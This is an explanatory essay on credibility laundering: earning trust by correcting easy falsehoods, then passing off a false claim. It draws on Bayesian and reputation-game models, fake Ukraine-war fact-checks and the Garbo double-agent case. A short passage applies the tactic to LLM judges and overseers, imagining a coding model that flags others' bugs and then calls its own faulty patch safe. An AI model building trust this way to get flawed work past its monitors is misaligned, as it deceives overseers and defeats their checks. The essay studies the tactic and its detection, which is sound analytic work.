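# Credibility laundering: correcting easy falsehoods so that new ones are believed

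## What the tactic is and what would show that it works

In credibility laundering, a source earns trust by correcting plainly false claims, then uses that trust to get a false claim of its own believed. The audience may be a newspaper reader, an intelligence service, or a language model that checks another model's work. People who cannot check a claim themselves consider who is making it, and they give the benefit of the doubt to a source that has been right before. This habit is mostly sensible, but the tactic exploits it.

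In a hypothetical example, a health account on a social network posts three accurate corrections in a week, explaining that magnets do not draw viruses out of the blood, that an onion in the sock does not cure pneumonia, and that drinking seawater does not reverse diabetes. Each post links to a proper medical source and gets grateful replies. The following week, the account claims that people with high blood pressure can take a herbal extract instead of their tablets. The account's owner sells the extract, which has no effect.

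The three cures are easy falsehoods, which are false claims that a deceiver loses nothing by refuting, because the audience already doubts them or can check them quickly. Each of the three posts is a debunk, a correction of someone else's false claim. Each is also a staged correction, meaning a true correction that its maker publishes to gain trust for a later false claim. The recommendation of the extract is the payload claim, the falsehood that the earlier corrections are meant to make believable. Only its purpose distinguishes a staged correction from other debunks, and a follower who has read just the first week's posts cannot see that purpose.

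### Three ways to stage a correction

The health account used the simplest method, debunking falsehoods that were actually circulating. A suspicious follower who looks up the onion cure will find people who believe in it and doctors who reject it, so checking only makes the account more credible. The drawback is that the deceiver depends on whatever falsehoods are circulating, and other people may refute them first.

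A deceiver can also invent a falsehood, attribute it to somebody else and refute it. ProPublica's *In the Ukraine Conflict, Fake Fact-Checks Are Being Used to Spread Disinformation* describes more than a dozen videos from early 2022 that debunked Ukrainian fakes which, as far as anyone could find, nobody had ever shared. The fakes were deliberately crude, as the Clemson University economist Patrick Warren showed South Carolina Public Radio (2022), so they were easy to debunk. Such a video can be right about the footage (one explosion did date from 2017) but wrong about who had misused it. A checker can detect the deception by searching for the original fake and finding nothing. These videos are also fake fact-checks, which are false or misleading items presented as fact-checks. The claim they were made to spread, that Ukrainians were fabricating evidence of Russian attacks, is part of the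 correction instead of following it.

The remaining option is for the source to plant an error and then correct it. The health account might post the wrong dose for a common painkiller, then apologise the next morning and give the right one. A source's correction of its own earlier error is called a self-correction. Unlike debunking, it makes the account look a little less knowledgeable, which its operator accepts in the hope that it will look much more honest.

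### Competence, honesty and calibrated trust

That trade is possible because credibility has two parts, competence and honesty. According to Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a reliable informant must have genuine information and must intend to share it. A source can have one without the other. An uncle may sincerely believe that the onion works, and a salesman may know that the extract is useless. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, divides the second part further, using a list from research on trust: ability, benevolence and moral integrity. He describes how manipulators fake each of them. For AI systems that people use as sources of knowledge, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls for competence and virtuous behaviour, and adds falsifiability.

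Correcting easy falsehoods seems a poor way to show either knowledge or honesty. An account that refutes claims its followers already find ridiculous shows no knowledge beyond theirs. It also shows little honesty, because it had nothing to gain from lying about magnets. Sperber and colleagues note that a communicator who can get the same effect from a truth or a falsehood may well prefer the truth, since truths are easier to manage. Liars therefore say many true things, and how much one more true statement should count in a source's favour is a problem for probability theory.

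Porter's account suggests that a deceiver would gain more trust from a correction that surprises people and that they can confirm in a minute than from one that tells them what they already knew. Audiences remember a source that was right about something shocking better than one that was right about the weather. One of Porter's examples is the American broadcaster Alex Jones, who told new listeners to search for reports that the Pentagon had tested a "gay bomb". They found the BBC and the *Guardian* confirming that the US military had looked into such a weapon. The reports did not support Jones's further claim that the government had used it on troops, but a newcomer could still conclude that Jones was well informed. Porter draws on examples and psychological findings about interest but did not test staged corrections, so their effect is a prediction.

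The deceiver wants the receiver to rely on the source too much. Trust calibration is how closely a receiver's reliance on a source matches the source's real reliability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their machines. Researchers usually test it by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how far its users follow it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls reliance that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust, and reliance that falls short of it undertrust.

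Receivers mostly estimate a source's reliability from its track record, meaning how often they have seen it be right. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which even three-year-olds took an informant's past accuracy into account. But the deceiver chooses what goes into the record. The health account was right in three posts out of four, so a follower who relied on it three quarters of the time would match its average accuracy but might still throw away the tablets. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that calibration depends on recognising when a system is reliable and when it is not. A receiver's overall level of trust does not determine whether they can do this.

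The tactic can also target software. An LLM judge is a large language model that developers use to score, compare or approve answers, claims or work, because, as *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) explains, human evaluation is costly and hard to scale. An overseer is a person or model responsible for checking what an AI system says or does. Both face the same problem as followers when they cannot verify everything they are shown. For example, a coding model might flag three obvious bugs in other people's code and then describe its own faulty patch as safe.

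According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's verdicts as ground truth or correct them only roughly, so a judge's misplaced trust can cause errors downstream. In the experiments of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued for competing answers before a judge model. Under the first set of instructions, the judge accepted quotations that had failed verification as readily as verified ones. More explicit instructions fixed this. This result covers only models from early 2024 and one kind of evidence, and it doesn't show whether a judge gives extra credit to a source that has corrected others.

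### Neighbouring practices

Information laundering has a similar name but works almost in reverse. Carrasco Rodríguez (2020), in *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region*, defines it as a process in which a network of intermediaries legitimises false or deceitful information by gradually distorting it and obscuring where it came from. It has the same three phases as money laundering. In placement, someone distorts information. In layering, intermediaries distort it further and spread it. In integration, legitimate media or ordinary users accept it and it enters public debate. In an example from Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*, a Nigerian news site ran a fabricated story that Ukraine's first lady had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery, and other African outlets carried it too.

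Information laundering hides a claim's source and makes the claim more believable by having it seem to come from many places. *How the Kremlin launders disinformation around the globe* (2024), from the Centre for Information Resilience, states the premise that audiences tend to trust what different organisations report. The health account instead puts its name on everything, so that followers come to trust the name. Exposing the source is therefore a better defence against information laundering. Tracing the jewellery story to its origin would do much to discredit it, whereas the health account's followers already know who recommended the extract. A deceiver could combine the two tactics by building trust in an outlet with staged corrections and then using it to spread a laundered story.

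Honest fact-checking is harder to distinguish from the tactic, since an honest fact-checker also corrects plain falsehoods and becomes more trusted as a result. According to Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth*, members of the International Fact-Checking Network commit to transparency, fairness, non-partisanship and rigorous methods, and must pass further checks to be certified. These safeguards let outsiders inspect a checker's methods, but not what it intends to publish later. Until a careful deceiver publishes the new falsehoods, its output may be the same as an honest fact-checker's, so anyone who wants to show that a real operation used the tactic needs evidence of a plan, or at least of what came afterwards.

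Mixing truth and falsehood, which Cardiff University calls blending, is an older and broader practice than credibility laundering. Smithsonian magazine's *One of the Allies' Secret Weapons Against the Nazis* describes how British propagandists in the Second World War ran radio stations that posed as German ones and mixed false stories with accurate news and dance music. Their chief, Sefton Delmer, gave the staff a formula: "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt." The surrounding truth helps the lie pass unnoticed. Order played some part even there, since an American intelligence memo valued the music for putting listeners in "the proper frame of mind for the subversive material that follows". But songs and soccer results don't correct false beliefs, and Delmer's formula adds dirt before the cover has built up a record of accuracy. The success of such a mixture is therefore weak evidence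 that staged corrections work, because they depend more specifically on what comes first.

### Four steps that must all hold

For credibility laundering to work as its users intend, four things have to be true.

1. Corrections raise the audience's trust in the source, or preserve trust that was already there.
2. That trust carries over from the corrections to new claims.
3. It carries over even when the new claim is false.
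4. The order matters: the payload claim convinces more people when corrections come first than it does alone.

Evidence about the tactic is useful to the extent that it bears on these steps, and few studies test the whole sequence. Separate findings about each step are weaker evidence than one experiment that runs from the corrections to the new falsehood, because the people who think better of a source after a correction may not be the ones who later believe its lie.

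An experiment on AI advice provides a fairly complete test. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. On the four introductory questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the final question, it argued for a true or a false answer, and the researchers measured how far people followed it. Some participants were told the correct answer after each judgment (ground-truth feedback). The design tests whether a track record affects how people respond to a later falsehood, though arguing for answers to quiz questions is not quite the same as debunking other people's claims.

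One of the results explains why the first step includes preserving trust as well as raising it. Reliance on the assistants tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of error. If an audience already trusts a source, corrections can add little trust, but they may still preserve it until the source introduces the new falsehood. A study that tests only for a rise in trust would miss this effect.

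Whether trust then spreads to new claims depends on how specific that trust is. Sperber and colleagues say that people would ideally allot trust by topic, audience and circumstance. In their example, a woman called Joan is usually a good guide to Japanese prints, but someone buying a print from her should be more cautious about her opinion of it. The extract is a similar case, because the subject is familiar but the source's interest in it has changed. Such distinctions take effort, and people often fall back on a general impression of the source, as the deceiver hopes they will. A questionnaire about how trustworthy a source seems after a correction measures only that general impression. To find out whether the trust carries over, researchers have to present people with a new claim and see whether they believe it.

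The claim also has to be false. If the source is always accurate, finding that people follow it shows only that they rely on a good source, as they should. People may reject a false claim even from a source they trust, because it contradicts something they know or because a question or two reveals that it is wrong.

Order is the part of the tactic that studies can most easily leave untested. If 30 people in 100 believe the claim about the extract when a stranger posts it, and 30 in 100 also believe it after reading the three corrections, the account has deceived 30 followers but its corrections have achieved nothing. A study can detect this only if it includes a group that sees the payload alone. A second group could read the same four posts with the extract first, to separate the effect of their order from the effect of seeing them together. A third could read three true posts that correct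 nobody, such as a clinic's opening hours, before the payload, to test whether corrections do more than other accurate posts. The corrections could even reduce belief in the payload, since three posts in a row about sham cures may make followers suspicious of the fourth.

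## Formal models: what a correction should be worth as evidence

A true correction counts in a source's favour only to the extent that a deceiver would have been less likely to make it. Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, turns this into arithmetic, which is easiest to do with odds. A follower who gives a source an even chance of being honest holds odds of 1 to 1, and one who is 75% sure holds odds of 3 to 1. Each observation changes the odds by multiplication:

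odds of honesty afterwards = odds of honesty before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the source is honest than if it is deceptive. If honest and deceptive sources are equally likely to do something, the ratio is 1, and a follower who sees a source do it learns nothing about whether that source is honest.

### Ten refutations

Suppose an honest health account refutes 95% of the easy falsehoods it sees and misses the rest because nobody was online. A deceiver building up trust refutes 90%. One refutation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. Ten of them multiply the odds that the account is honest by about 1.7, so a follower who started at 50% should end at about 63%.

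A second follower reads the same ten posts but assumes that deceivers refute falsehoods only half the time. Each post then has a ratio of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, and ten posts multiply the odds by about 613. This follower ends up more than 99% sure that the account is honest.

Both followers apply the rule correctly, start from the same prior, and make the same assumptions about how honest accounts behave. The second follower is wrong only about how often deceivers tell the truth when they lose nothing by doing so.

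The deceiver gains if this error carries over to the payload claim. Suppose both followers initially think there is a 10% chance that the herbal extract works. An honest account would recommend the extract 95% of the time if it worked and 5% of the time, by mistake, if it did not. A deceiver who sells the extract would recommend it either way. The table gives the results for four assumptions about deceivers.

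| Share of easy falsehoods that the follower thinks deceivers refute | Likelihood ratio of one refutation | Belief that the account is honest after ten refutations | Belief that the extract works after the account then recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 75% | 1.27 | 91% | 45% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 63% | 21% |
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 17% |

The bottom row also shows what a follower would believe after seeing no refutations. Ten staged corrections therefore raise belief in the extract by four percentage points if the follower knows how deceivers behave (90%), and by fifty if the follower thinks that deceivers behave like coin tosses.

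Failing to refute an easy falsehood is much stronger evidence about an account's honesty than refuting one. If an honest account leaves 5% of easy falsehoods unrefuted and a deceiver leaves 10%, one miss halves the odds that the account is honest. Each refutation raises those odds by only about 6%, so it takes about thirteen to restore them.

The multiplication also treats the ten posts as independent, but a deceiver with a plan doesn't decide separately whether to make each one. Perhaps 90% of deceivers would carry the plan through to the tenth post. An honest account sometimes misses a post, so its chance of making all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The unbroken run is then evidence against the account, and lowers a follower's confidence that it is honest from 50% to about 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a perfect record of easy corrections need not be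 evidence of honesty.

A correction can be stronger evidence of honesty when it goes against the source's own interests. Suppose the account tells its followers that a favorable study of the extract it sells was badly done. If 60% of honest sellers and only 10% of deceivers would do this, the likelihood ratio is 6, about the same as for thirty-three easy refutations combined.

### Judging a source by what one already believes

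The second follower's figure of one half has a respectable origin, though it looks careless. Followers seldom learn from an independent authority whether a source was right, but they can check whether its claims fit their own opinion. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two Bayesian models of a receiver who does this. In both, the receiver's view of the source affects how they judge the claim, and vice versa.

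The simpler model comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable source reports at random, as if by flipping a coin. Let h be the probability the receiver gave a claim before hearing it. A reliable source would make the claim with probability h, because it makes the claim only if it is true, and an unreliable source would make it with probability one half. The likelihood ratio for reliability is therefore 2h, which is above 1 if the receiver already thought the claim more likely true than false and below 1 if the receiver thought it more likely false. For example, a source gains a little credibility by saying that the Earth is round and loses credibility by saying that it is flat.

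This explains how a source can earn credit by refuting what its audience already rejects. If followers are 95% sure that an onion in the sock does not cure pneumonia, an account that tells them so has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, the same as the second follower's figure and close to the maximum of 2. The followers have judged the account by whether it agrees with them. They have learned nothing about pneumonia from the post, and no outside fact has confirmed that the account is right.

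The source deserves some of this credit. In this model an unreliable source is an ignorant one, and ten right answers are good evidence that a source is not guessing. But a deceiver knows the answer and chooses when to give it. The follower has given the source an easy test of competence and treated the result as a measure of honesty, the other part of credibility.

Under the same formula, honest sources lose credibility when they take on harder subjects. A doctor who corrects a myth that most patients believe, with h at only 20%, has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so this one correction cuts the odds that the doctor is reliable by more than half. A deceiver who corrects only easy myths, such as those about magnets and onions, will look more reliable than the doctor until somebody checks.

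If the patient instead looks the matter up and finds that the doctor was right, the ratio becomes 2, however unlikely the claim had seemed. Surprise alone therefore adds nothing in this model once a claim is confirmed. It would add a good deal if an ignorant source had many wrong answers to choose from. If a guesser has one chance in twenty of making the right claim, for example, a confirmed claim has a ratio of 20. This gives some support to Porter's idea that surprising corrections which people can quickly confirm win more trust than obvious ones, at least when the corrections are also specific. Again, they raise the audience's estimate of the source's competence.

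A payload claim is usually unexpected, so the source loses some credibility as soon as it makes one. On the figures used for the table, an honest account would recommend the extract only 14% of the time, because the extract probably doesn't work, while a deceiver always would. A follower who hears the recommendation should therefore cut the odds that the account is honest to about a seventh of what they were. The follower who was 63% sure of the account's honesty drops to 19% and will probably stop listening. The one who was more than 99% sure drops to just under 99%, so a deceiver who has built up that much trust can lie and still look honest.

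In the other model, which Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed, reliability runs along a scale. A perfectly reliable source is at the top, a source that guesses at random is in the middle, and a source so consistently wrong that the receiver should believe the opposite of whatever it claims is at the bottom. This sets a limit on credibility laundering. An account that followers already take for a systematic liar could not begin to earn trust by refuting the onion cure, because its refutation would make the cure seem slightly more likely to work.

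People seem to judge a claim partly by who makes it, and also to revise their opinion of the speaker based on the claim. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in an earlier conference paper of the same title, had 91 people rate six claims from 0 to 10 before and after imagining that a particular person had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On average, ratings rose by 1.9 points when the speaker was reliable and fell by 0.7 when the speaker was not, so participants treated some speakers' word as evidence against a claim. Another 131 people rated the speaker instead, before and after hearing the claim, and their ratings depended on whether they would have expected the claim. Participants in the 2018 experiments also tended to revise their opinions of a source spontaneously.

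These experiments bear on only part of the first of the tactic's four steps. The speakers were imaginary, each made one claim on a topic, and none of them refuted anybody. The experiments didn't test whether credit from ten agreeable claims accumulates as the formula predicts, or whether that credit then makes a falsehood more believable. They do show that people give speakers credit for agreeing with them, even without outside confirmation, which a deceiver needs in order to gain credibility by correcting easy falsehoods.

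### Friends, enemies and cashing in

The models so far represent the deceiver's behaviour with an assumed number. Economists who study reputation instead derive that behaviour from what the deceiver wants. The classic treatment is Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), in which a receiver depends on a source whose motives are uncertain. The source may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the reverse. The two deal with each other repeatedly, and some occasions matter more than others. Each time, the source knows something the receiver doesn't and makes a statement about it. The receiver acts, and then finds out whether the statement was true.

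A friend always tells the truth. An enemy also tells the truth while little is at stake, because one discovered lie would end the receiver's trust, but lies once the stakes are high enough to justify losing it. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) write in *Reputation Pays* that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to have more opportunities later.

A two-period example is enough to show the logic. A follower receives two tips from the same source, the first worth £10 and the second £100. A follower who acts on a tip gains that amount if the tip is true and loses it if the tip is false. An enemy's gains and losses are the reverse of the follower's. If the follower ignores a tip, nobody gains or loses. After the first tip, the follower learns whether it was true.

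It is easiest to start with the second day, when the enemy has no reputation left to protect and will lie. The follower knows this and acts on the second tip only if the source is more likely to be a friend than an enemy. If the enemy lies on the first day, the total gain is £10, because the follower then ignores the second tip. Telling the truth on the first day costs the enemy £10 but brings in £100 the next day if the follower still trusts the source, for a total of £90. The enemy therefore waits until the second day to lie. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the second tip is worth more than twice the first. If the second tip were worth £15, the enemy would make £5 by waiting and £10 by lying at once.

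Now suppose that the follower understands the whole game and starts out 60% sure that the source is a friend. The first tip proves true. The follower correctly acts on the second, because a 60% chance of gaining £100 and a 40% chance of losing £100 are worth £20 on average. In four cases out of ten, the source turns out to be an enemy and the follower loses £100 despite having reasoned well.

### When early truth proves nothing

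However, the first tip did nothing to persuade this follower. Friends and enemies all tell the truth on the first day, so a true tip has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the follower is still 60% sure. The same person would have acted on a £100 tip from a source that had never spoken. A lie would have destroyed the follower's trust, so telling the truth early preserved that trust but did not increase it. If an audience reasons this way, the payload claim convinces as many people alone as after a run of corrections, and the tactic's fourth step fails.

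The outcome is different when the follower is more suspicious and starts out only 40% sure that the source is a friend. If all enemies tell the truth on the first day, the follower is still at 40% on the second and ignores the tip, so an enemy would do better to lie at once. But if all enemies did that, a true first tip would prove that the source was a friend, and an enemy would do better to tell the truth. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which enemies tell the truth on the first day two times in three, just often enough for a true first tip to raise the follower from 40% to 50%. At 50% the follower is indifferent between acting on the £100 tip and ignoring it, and acts one time in five, which is more often than if the follower had heard only the second tip. Early truth persuades here because some enemies lie on the first day to gain the £10, so a true first tip is some evidence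 that the source is a friend.

Salonen and Wiberg work through a longer case, similar to one by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board must fill a post in each of five periods. One candidate is dull but safe and always gives the board half a unit of benefit. The other is more able, and gives the board one unit if they follow the policy it wants and nothing if they follow the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate shares its aims. With only one period, the board would choose the safe candidate.

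With five periods, the board appoints the able candidate at the start. Both types follow the board's policy for the first three periods, and the board's belief stays at one third because everyone expects good behaviour from both. In the fourth period, a candidate with opposed aims defects half the time, so good behaviour is now evidence and raises the board's belief to one half. In the fifth, a candidate with opposed aims who has been reappointed always defects. Such a candidate gives up a unit of satisfaction in each of the first three periods by imitating the other type, but still has an expected total of 10 units, compared with 7 for one who defects in the first period and never gets the post again.

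The board also gains, because an enemy who behaves like a friend for three periods is as useful as a friend during them. Readers of a deceptive health account likewise get some accurate posts. But the board learns only from the period in which it had some reason to expect a betrayal. The same principle appears in later work on reputation. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a long-lived player, such as a firm, who announces an intended action to one customer after another and then keeps or breaks the promise. Customers who act as if they distrust an announcement must think the firm quite likely to break its word, so when the firm keeps it, their belief in its honesty has to rise.

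Easy falsehoods fail this test almost by definition. In the two-period game, the enemy gave up £10 by telling the truth on the first day. An account that refutes the onion cure gives up nothing, so in effect the first tip is worth £0. No enemy is tempted to lie, so none drops out early, and the 40% follower has no reason to move from 40%. A fully strategic audience that begins with more doubt than trust will ignore the payload claim however many easy corrections came before it. Sobel writes that a source becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but the refutation of an easy falsehood is accurate without being valuable.

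Low stakes at the start are not suspicious in themselves. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a related game in which one player chooses how much is at stake in each period. The hidden bias there belongs to the receiver, who may misuse the adviser's information, rather than to the adviser. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both sides is to start small and let the stakes grow, and the larger the conflict, the smaller the start and the faster the growth. The early stakes are still large enough to tempt the biased player, who in each period is indifferent between behaving well and exploiting the information, so that good behaviour builds reputation at the right speed. A cautious reader could similarly test a new source on small matters first, provided a dishonest source would have something to gain from getting them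 wrong.

What the audience can see also matters. In the main version of Fudenberg and colleagues' model, customers see whether the firm kept its past promises but not what those promises were. An opportunistic firm that is patient enough can then do as well as if it could commit itself in advance. This guarantee can fail when customers see the entire history of announcements and actions, because the firm then also has to make the kind of announcement an honest firm would make. Followers who remember only that an account has "always been right" are like the customers in the main version. Those who scroll back through its posts can ask why an honest account would have chosen to post about magnets.

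### Saving a deception for high stakes

A deceiver who has built up trust still has to decide when to use it. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) treats this as one case of a wider problem. A government may have a cracked code, a new weapon or a double agent whom the other side believes. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so the government must choose between using it now and saving it for a later occasion that may matter more.

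Axelrod proves that the best policy in the basic model is to set a threshold, hold the resource back while the stakes are below it, and use the resource the first time they reach it. The trade-off is illustrated by a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes, waiting costs money, and the player chooses which rolls to act on. A player who acts on any roll can expect to win $7. Waiting for a three or better raises this to $8.25, the best result available. Waiting for a five or better lowers it to $6, and waiting for a six loses $3 on average.

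Under the threshold rule, a source's good track record is most misleading when it matters most. Until then, the receiver has seen the source only on occasions below the threshold, when it was always truthful. If the receiver treats these as a fair sample, they will be most confident in the source when the large occasion comes. Axelrod warns national leaders that they may be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. The sociologist Erving Goffman had suggested that nothing should be trusted when the stakes are high enough, but Axelrod replies that something has to be. For example, a patient who refused all medical advice on serious matters would avoid the extract but would also go without the tablets.

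For staged corrections too, the stakes depend on both the importance of the occasion and how well the resource fits it. A resource that concerns tanks is of little use in an air battle, and a health account's reputation would do little to make a claim about an election believable. The risk of losing the resource while it is unused also affects how long to wait. If that risk accumulates each year and important occasions are rare, the owner has more reason to use the resource early for a lesser purpose. An operator who expects a platform to suspend an account within months therefore has little reason to wait years for the best opportunity to lie.

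A publisher of falsehoods has less need than Axelrod's governments to wait for a high-stakes occasion, because he can partly create one. Axelrod assumes that the stakes arise independently of the decision to use the resource. But the owner of the health account invented the claim about the extract and could time it for the week in which a rival drug was withdrawn from sale. Axelrod also notes that treaty designers can sometimes avoid high-stakes occasions by dividing implementation into stages of roughly equal importance, so that no stage is worth a betrayal.

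### Honest error as cover

In Sobel's game, the receiver finds out what was true and a friend never lies, so a single lie exposes an enemy. An enemy can therefore exploit a good reputation only once. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to sources whose private information is unreliable. Their manipulators are company insiders and financial gurus who, in Gelsomini's description, may make false announcements and trade on the mispricing that follows. Since even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, investors cannot tell a lie from a mistake. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

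A small calculation shows how much this protects a manipulator. Suppose an honest tipster is right 80% of the time, while a manipulator with equally good information reverses half the tips and so is right only half the time. A false tip then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, compared with zero in Sobel's game. It lowers an investor's confidence in the tipster's honesty from 80% to about 62%. Each accurate tip has a ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so two of them bring the investor back to about 80%. Over a long period the manipulator would still lose credibility, because half of the tips are wrong, but a manipulator could choose to lie less often.

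True statements can also repair a reputation between one lie and the next, and again how much they help depends on how hard they were to make. Two accurate stock tips undo the damage of one false tip, because a manipulator would often have got them wrong on purpose. The same tipster would need to refute seventeen easy falsehoods to recover as much, if each refutation had the ratio of 1.056 from the health account.

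Noise also lets a deceiver correct himself without giving himself away. If friends never err, an enemy who plants a wrong dose and apologises for it the next morning reveals that he is an enemy. If honest sources sometimes make mistakes, the apology fits an honest source at least as well as a dishonest one, and possibly better if followers think that liars seldom admit to errors. This belief plays the same part as the second follower's assumption about refutations. A deceiver who knows that followers hold it will admit to a small error.

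### How real receivers reason

All these results depend on what receivers assume about deceivers, which the theory cannot tell us. Hearing truths that are easy to tell will hardly raise the trust of an audience that expects them from everyone, but will raise it far too much if the audience assumes liars mostly say false things. In the models of Sobel and his successors, receivers work out the deceiver's best plan and form their beliefs accordingly, so the overly trusting audience cannot exist in equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's.

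There are good reasons to doubt that people are so thorough. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, points out that when two parties' interests are directly opposed and messages don't directly affect payoffs, the receiver should ignore what the sender says in any equilibrium. Equilibrium reasoning therefore doesn't explain why deception is common and succeeds even between declared enemies, or why liars so often tell lies that would help them if the audience simply believed what it was told.

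Distrust doesn't always protect people from deception either. In an example Crawford takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. The signal was true, but it misled him because he expected a lie. A reader who assumed that every diligent fact-checker was preparing a fraud would make the same kind of mistake and reject many honest corrections.

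Only observation can show how receivers actually treat a clean record. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), people played a game of this type in the laboratory, and most receivers who had seen no lie before the decisive moment were not cautious when it came. Researchers can hold a language model to the same Bayesian standard if they also measure how often it expects a deceiver to tell the truth. Without that figure, they cannot tell whether a model that becomes 99% sure of a source after ten easy refutations is updating badly or updating correctly from a false belief about how liars behave.

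## Case reports: wartime double agents and fake fact-checkers

In June 1944, the German high command had to decide how much to trust Juan Pujol, an agent who had just told it the truth. Pujol, a Spaniard in England, appeared to run a network of informants for Germany. He really worked for MI5, the British security service, under the code name Garbo, and the informants did not exist. MI5's *Agent GARBO* repeats the common description of him as the greatest double agent of the war. His case is unusually good evidence about deceivers who tell the truth first, because the British were reading German messages and could see how the Germans reacted.

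### Garbo's late warning

Garbo's reports were part of Fortitude, two deception plans meant to hide where the Allies would invade and how strong they were. According to *What's the context* (2014), from the British government's history blog, one plan suggested an attack on Norway and the other on the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast nearest England. On MI5's instructions, double agents sent reports from imaginary networks, which made both plans more credible.

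Just before the Normandy landings of 6 June, the British authorised Garbo to tell the Germans that the invasion was coming. Thames & Hudson's *Garbo, MI5's most extraordinary double agent* explains that they timed the message to make no military difference, and that its purpose was to maintain his credibility. On 9 June he used that credibility to report falsely that the landings were a distraction and that the main attack was still to come in the Pas-de-Calais. To support this, he also claimed falsely that 75 divisions had massed in England before the invasion, so many of them had yet to land, according to BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*.

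On 8 June, before the report arrived, the German high command had authorised moving the powerful 1st SS Panzer armoured division and the Fifteenth Army to Normandy, where the Allies had only a narrow foothold. Garbo's German handler passed the report to the high command, and the Germans kept troops around Calais in case of a second landing. The Allies learned that the high command had accepted the story from a decrypted message, which Google Arts & Culture displays.

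Some accounts go further. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* says the Germans diverted 22 divisions to Calais because they believed Garbo, and it dates his first messages about a diversion to 6 June itself. The BBC's version, in which troops stayed where they were, is more modest and makes the deception easier to understand, because an army needs less persuading to stay put than to move.

The British had used true information that arrived too late before. In November 1942, when the Allies landed in North Africa, Garbo wrote a letter reporting that a convoy had left Scotland. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but British intelligence held it back until the information was useless. The Germans replied that they were sorry it had come too late, but still called his reports magnificent.

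Whether they should have done so depends on how they expected a British-controlled agent to behave. Suppose that a loyal agent in Garbo's position would send a timely warning 40% of the time, a late one 40% and none 20%. If the Germans believed that the British would almost never let a controlled agent announce an invasion, and would send even a late warning only 10% of the time, a late warning quadruples the odds that the agent is loyal. But if they realised that the British might send late warnings 80% of the time and timely ones never, the lateness is suspicious and halves the odds, because a loyal agent would sometimes be on time.

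On the first of those assumptions, silence would have badly damaged Garbo's credibility. A controlled agent would stay silent 90% of the time and a loyal one only 20%, so silence would have cut the odds that he was loyal to less than a quarter of what they had been. He would also have looked incompetent if he had claimed informants all over England and failed to notice the largest seaborne invasion in history. The warning may therefore have been worth sending even if it won him no new trust.

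Garbo sent a true report and then a false one, which the receiver believed. The true report, a warning, added to his track record but didn't refute a falsehood. His case is therefore relevant to the tactic's later steps, but it doesn't show whether corrections earn trust.

The Garbo case also lacks a comparison. We can't know whether the Germans would have believed his message of 9 June if he had sent nothing before it, and they had other reasons to expect an attack at Calais. According to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*, the deception was designed to strengthen a belief that the high command already held. Other double agents told compatible stories, and the Allies built fake landing craft. Ward, in *D-Day*, writes that Hitler, the high command and the commander in the west all believed the intelligence reports, but also mentions confusion in the German command when the invasion came.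 Hitler had suspected in March that Normandy was a likely target, but had responded only by spreading the defences thinner. Because the Germans already expected an attack at Calais, they might have believed the lie from a source with a much poorer record.

### What Cold War practitioners said about truth

Around 1980, the CIA's Office of Research and Development collected ten principles from history, psychology and game theory in *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*. The first is that it is generally easier to make an opponent keep a belief than to change it with false evidence. Fortitude is an example. Another maxim, from Axelrod, is to save a deception until the stakes justify it.

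Another of the maxims, which applies to true and false material alike, is that apparent windfalls attract close scrutiny and targets often disbelieve them. A deceiver who gives away a startling truth may therefore make the receiver wonder why it was so easy to get. Garbo's late warning avoided this problem because it looked like the work of an agent who had tried and narrowly failed.

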